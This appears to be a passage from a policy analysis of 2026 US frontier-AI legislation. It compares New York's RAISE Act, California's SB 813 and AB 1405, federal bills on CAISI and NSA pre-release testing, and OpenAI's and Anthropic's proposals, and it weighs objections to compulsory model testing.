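New York's RAISE Act requires disclosure but no audit or government test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought it closer to California's disclosure law, SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to file a statement identifying the company and its owners before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. They will also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalties are the same as in Illinois, according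 to BillTrack50. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's Department of Financial Services will enforce the law and has broad authority to write rules under it. The details may therefore change.

California passed two laws on September 9, 2026 that deal mainly with auditors. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess the risks of AI models. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit to operate in California. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to join a new public registry, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

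SB 813 does give developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a recognized standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The audit can help a careful developer in court, but the victim can still argue that it was poor. A worthless audit would therefore help the developer less than it would if audits gave full legal protection.

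### What Congress is considering

Several bills would establish CAISI in law without requiring developers to use it. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators from both parties introduced in February 2026, would make CAISI permanent and have experts develop voluntary standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's present duties into law and order a study of whether it needs more authority. Transformer argues that this would help protect CAISI from political influence and might attract staff.

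The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would also make CAISI permanent, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The sponsors later split it into 11 bills so that committees could consider them separately. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the bills that cleared the House Science Committee had reached the House floor by September 17.

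The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, contains the package's safety rules. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December.

Only the American AI Security Act would clearly require a government test before release. The executive order of June 2026 leaves such tests voluntary. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the bill on November 10, and it went to two House committees. It would have the National Security Agency (NSA) do the testing instead of CAISI. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a review for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, lasting 30 days unless the government extends it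 by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before launching, but it could launch anyway if the government missed its deadline.

In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released legislative principles that also include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

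| Law or bill | Test before release? | Outside audit? | Disclosure? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Yes, by the developer; the Commission may evaluate | No yearly audit | Yes, largely to regulators | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No government test | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Yes | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | No government test | No | Yes | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
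| California SB 813 | No | Optional | None for developers | Signed; criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Auditors must register, but developers need not hire one | By auditors | Signed September 9, 2026 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act; AI Security and Innovation Act | No; they make CAISI permanent | No | No general duty | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | No government test | Yes, by verification organizations | Yes | Not passed |
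| American AI Security Act | Yes, by the NSA | No | Yes, to the NSA | Not passed |

### OpenAI's proposal for compulsory testing

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), released in early June, called for a compulsory test. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend changes, but it couldn't block a launch or delay one past a deadline set by law. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

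Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that this requirement would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. Suppose CAISI had enough staff for two 30-day reviews at a time, and five developers submitted models on the same day. With a 30-day deadline, three could launch untested. A developer could even try to avoid scrutiny by submitting its model when it knew competitors were about to submit theirs. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should bring a limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the example, a 30-day extension would let CAISI finish four of the five reviews.

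OpenAI's motive can be read in two ways, and The Decoder said both were probably right. The less flattering reading is that OpenAI wants rules that suit a large incumbent. The plan would replace state laws on the same risks with a single federal law. It focuses on catastrophes and leaves out privacy, fraud and discrimination, which Khan notes impose continuing costs on a company with many customers. A startup that built its first frontier model would also have to pass through what Khan calls a "tollbooth" of audits and evaluations.

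But some of the proposals could hurt OpenAI. Publishing CAISI's findings would have made results like UK AISI's, such as GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, harder to leave out of a launch-day summary. The blueprint also rejects blanket legal protection for severe harms. In its later policy statement, OpenAI went further and called for shared safety standards that would determine when development should slow or stop. The blogger thezvi thought the blueprint understated the problem but found it much better than expected.

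Motive is hard to establish, and a self-interested proposal can still be good. In the example of two competing developers, each wants the law because it is profitable. A better reason for caution is that the company would benefit from the weakest parts of its plan, which are the automatic permission and the lack of a power to block.

Anthropic proposed a stronger rule the same month. Dario Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the authorities should block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Qualified third parties would do the testing.

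Whether a tester should be able to stop a launch depends partly on the danger. If a model leaks customers' data, publicity and lawsuits can punish the developer and compensate the victims. Khan argues that these remedies fail for the worst disasters, because a lawsuit after a biological attack doesn't undo it. But officials who can block a model can also abuse that power. A developer that watched the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would want the law to list the permitted reasons for blocking a release and to guarantee a quick appeal to a court.

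### Four objections to compulsion

#### The law will be out of date

The 10^26-operation threshold in Illinois misses any dangerous model trained with less computing power. Even basic definitions can take years to settle. A law Congress passed in 2022 requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, but Khan notes that, four years later, the government still hadn't decided which incidents count. No accepted method exists for measuring whether people could lose control of a model, so a law requiring developers to pass such a test would mean little in practice today.

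Congress can reduce this problem by fixing the duty in the statute and letting an agency update the thresholds and methods, which, unlike a delivery deadline, need updating. The agency would normally have to publish each proposed rule and invite comments, which takes time. Khan sees an advantage in that procedure, because open consultation makes it harder for the companies with the most expertise to shape the rules privately.

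#### Large developers will benefit

Lawyers, auditors and secure test facilities cost much the same for a small developer as for a large one. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a developer with $40 billion in revenue would spend about 0.01% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 5%. Over time, that could leave fewer competitors and give the remaining ones more influence over the regulator.

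Illinois requires the audit only of developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom a $5 million cost is less than 1% of revenue. This exempts a small company even if its model is very dangerous. A government test could cover small developers too if taxpayers or an industry levy paid for it, since they would then have to provide only access and some staff time. Illinois and New York already charge large developers a share of what it costs to administer parts of their laws, so the basic mechanism for a levy exists.

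#### Developers will call their lawyers

A detailed agreement gives a developer's lawyers a reason to hand over only what the text lists, and fines would give them a stronger one. A tester who asks an engineer for an informal opinion might instead get a prepared statement a week later. That would be a loss, because several of the best findings came from close technical work.

It is hard to know how much less candid a law would make developers, since the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 already gave them a reason to be guarded. A statute could help by punishing developers for hiding a flaw but not for promptly reporting one. It would then penalize refusing access, delivering the wrong model or lying to testers.

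A law can also protect employees who report a problem. Under the Illinois act, a developer can't retaliate against safety employees who report a catastrophic danger, and large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel. A testing agreement between a company and an institute would protect employees much less, because they aren't parties to it.

#### The tester may not be good enough

A legal right to examine a model is of little use to an institute that can't find the model's flaws. CAISI has a small staff. Khan argues that its main constraints would be specialists' pay and secure facilities for classified work, because testing a model takes much less computing power than training one. Private assessors are also scarce, and Gottheimer says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

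A weak compulsory test could be worse than none if customers treated it as proof of safety. The law would therefore have to fund the tester before testing became compulsory. Khan adds that with only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself instead of waiting for a private auditing profession to develop.

The order of these steps matters especially if a federal law replaces state laws. If Congress canceled the Illinois audits on the day it passed a bill, and CAISI needed three more years to get ready, nobody would check developers in the meantime. Congress could avoid the gap by leaving each state rule in force until its federal replacement was working. The Illinois act already lets a developer comply by following a federal regime instead, but only one that includes equivalent independent audits.

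### A duty in law, with details in an agreement

A statute could make the most basic sample clauses binding on every frontier developer: notice of a new model, a minimum testing period, written replies to serious findings, and publication. The agreement would still settle matters that differ between companies, such as where the testers work, how they fine-tune the model, and which engineer answers their questions at night.

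A developer could stall by never agreeing on the details. To prevent this, the law could impose a standard set of terms if the two sides hadn't signed within, say, 60 days. If those terms gave testers broad access on the institute's conditions, the developer would have a good reason to negotiate terms that suited its systems better. If the standard terms were lenient, the developer would wait for them to apply.

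If the law guaranteed access, an institute would have less reason to soften a report to keep its access to the next model. It would still need the developer's goodwill to get the engineers' time and frank opinions, which a statute cannot easily compel.

Lawmakers can introduce powers in stages. Belfield describes a path in which developers first share their own test results, then independent bodies such as the safety institutes run tests, and eventually regulators decide whether a high-risk model may be released. A legislature following this path could require access and publication now, because CAISI can already test models and write reports. The legislature could add the power to block a launch only after CAISI had shown that it finished its reviews on time and that a second team repeating its tests got similar results.
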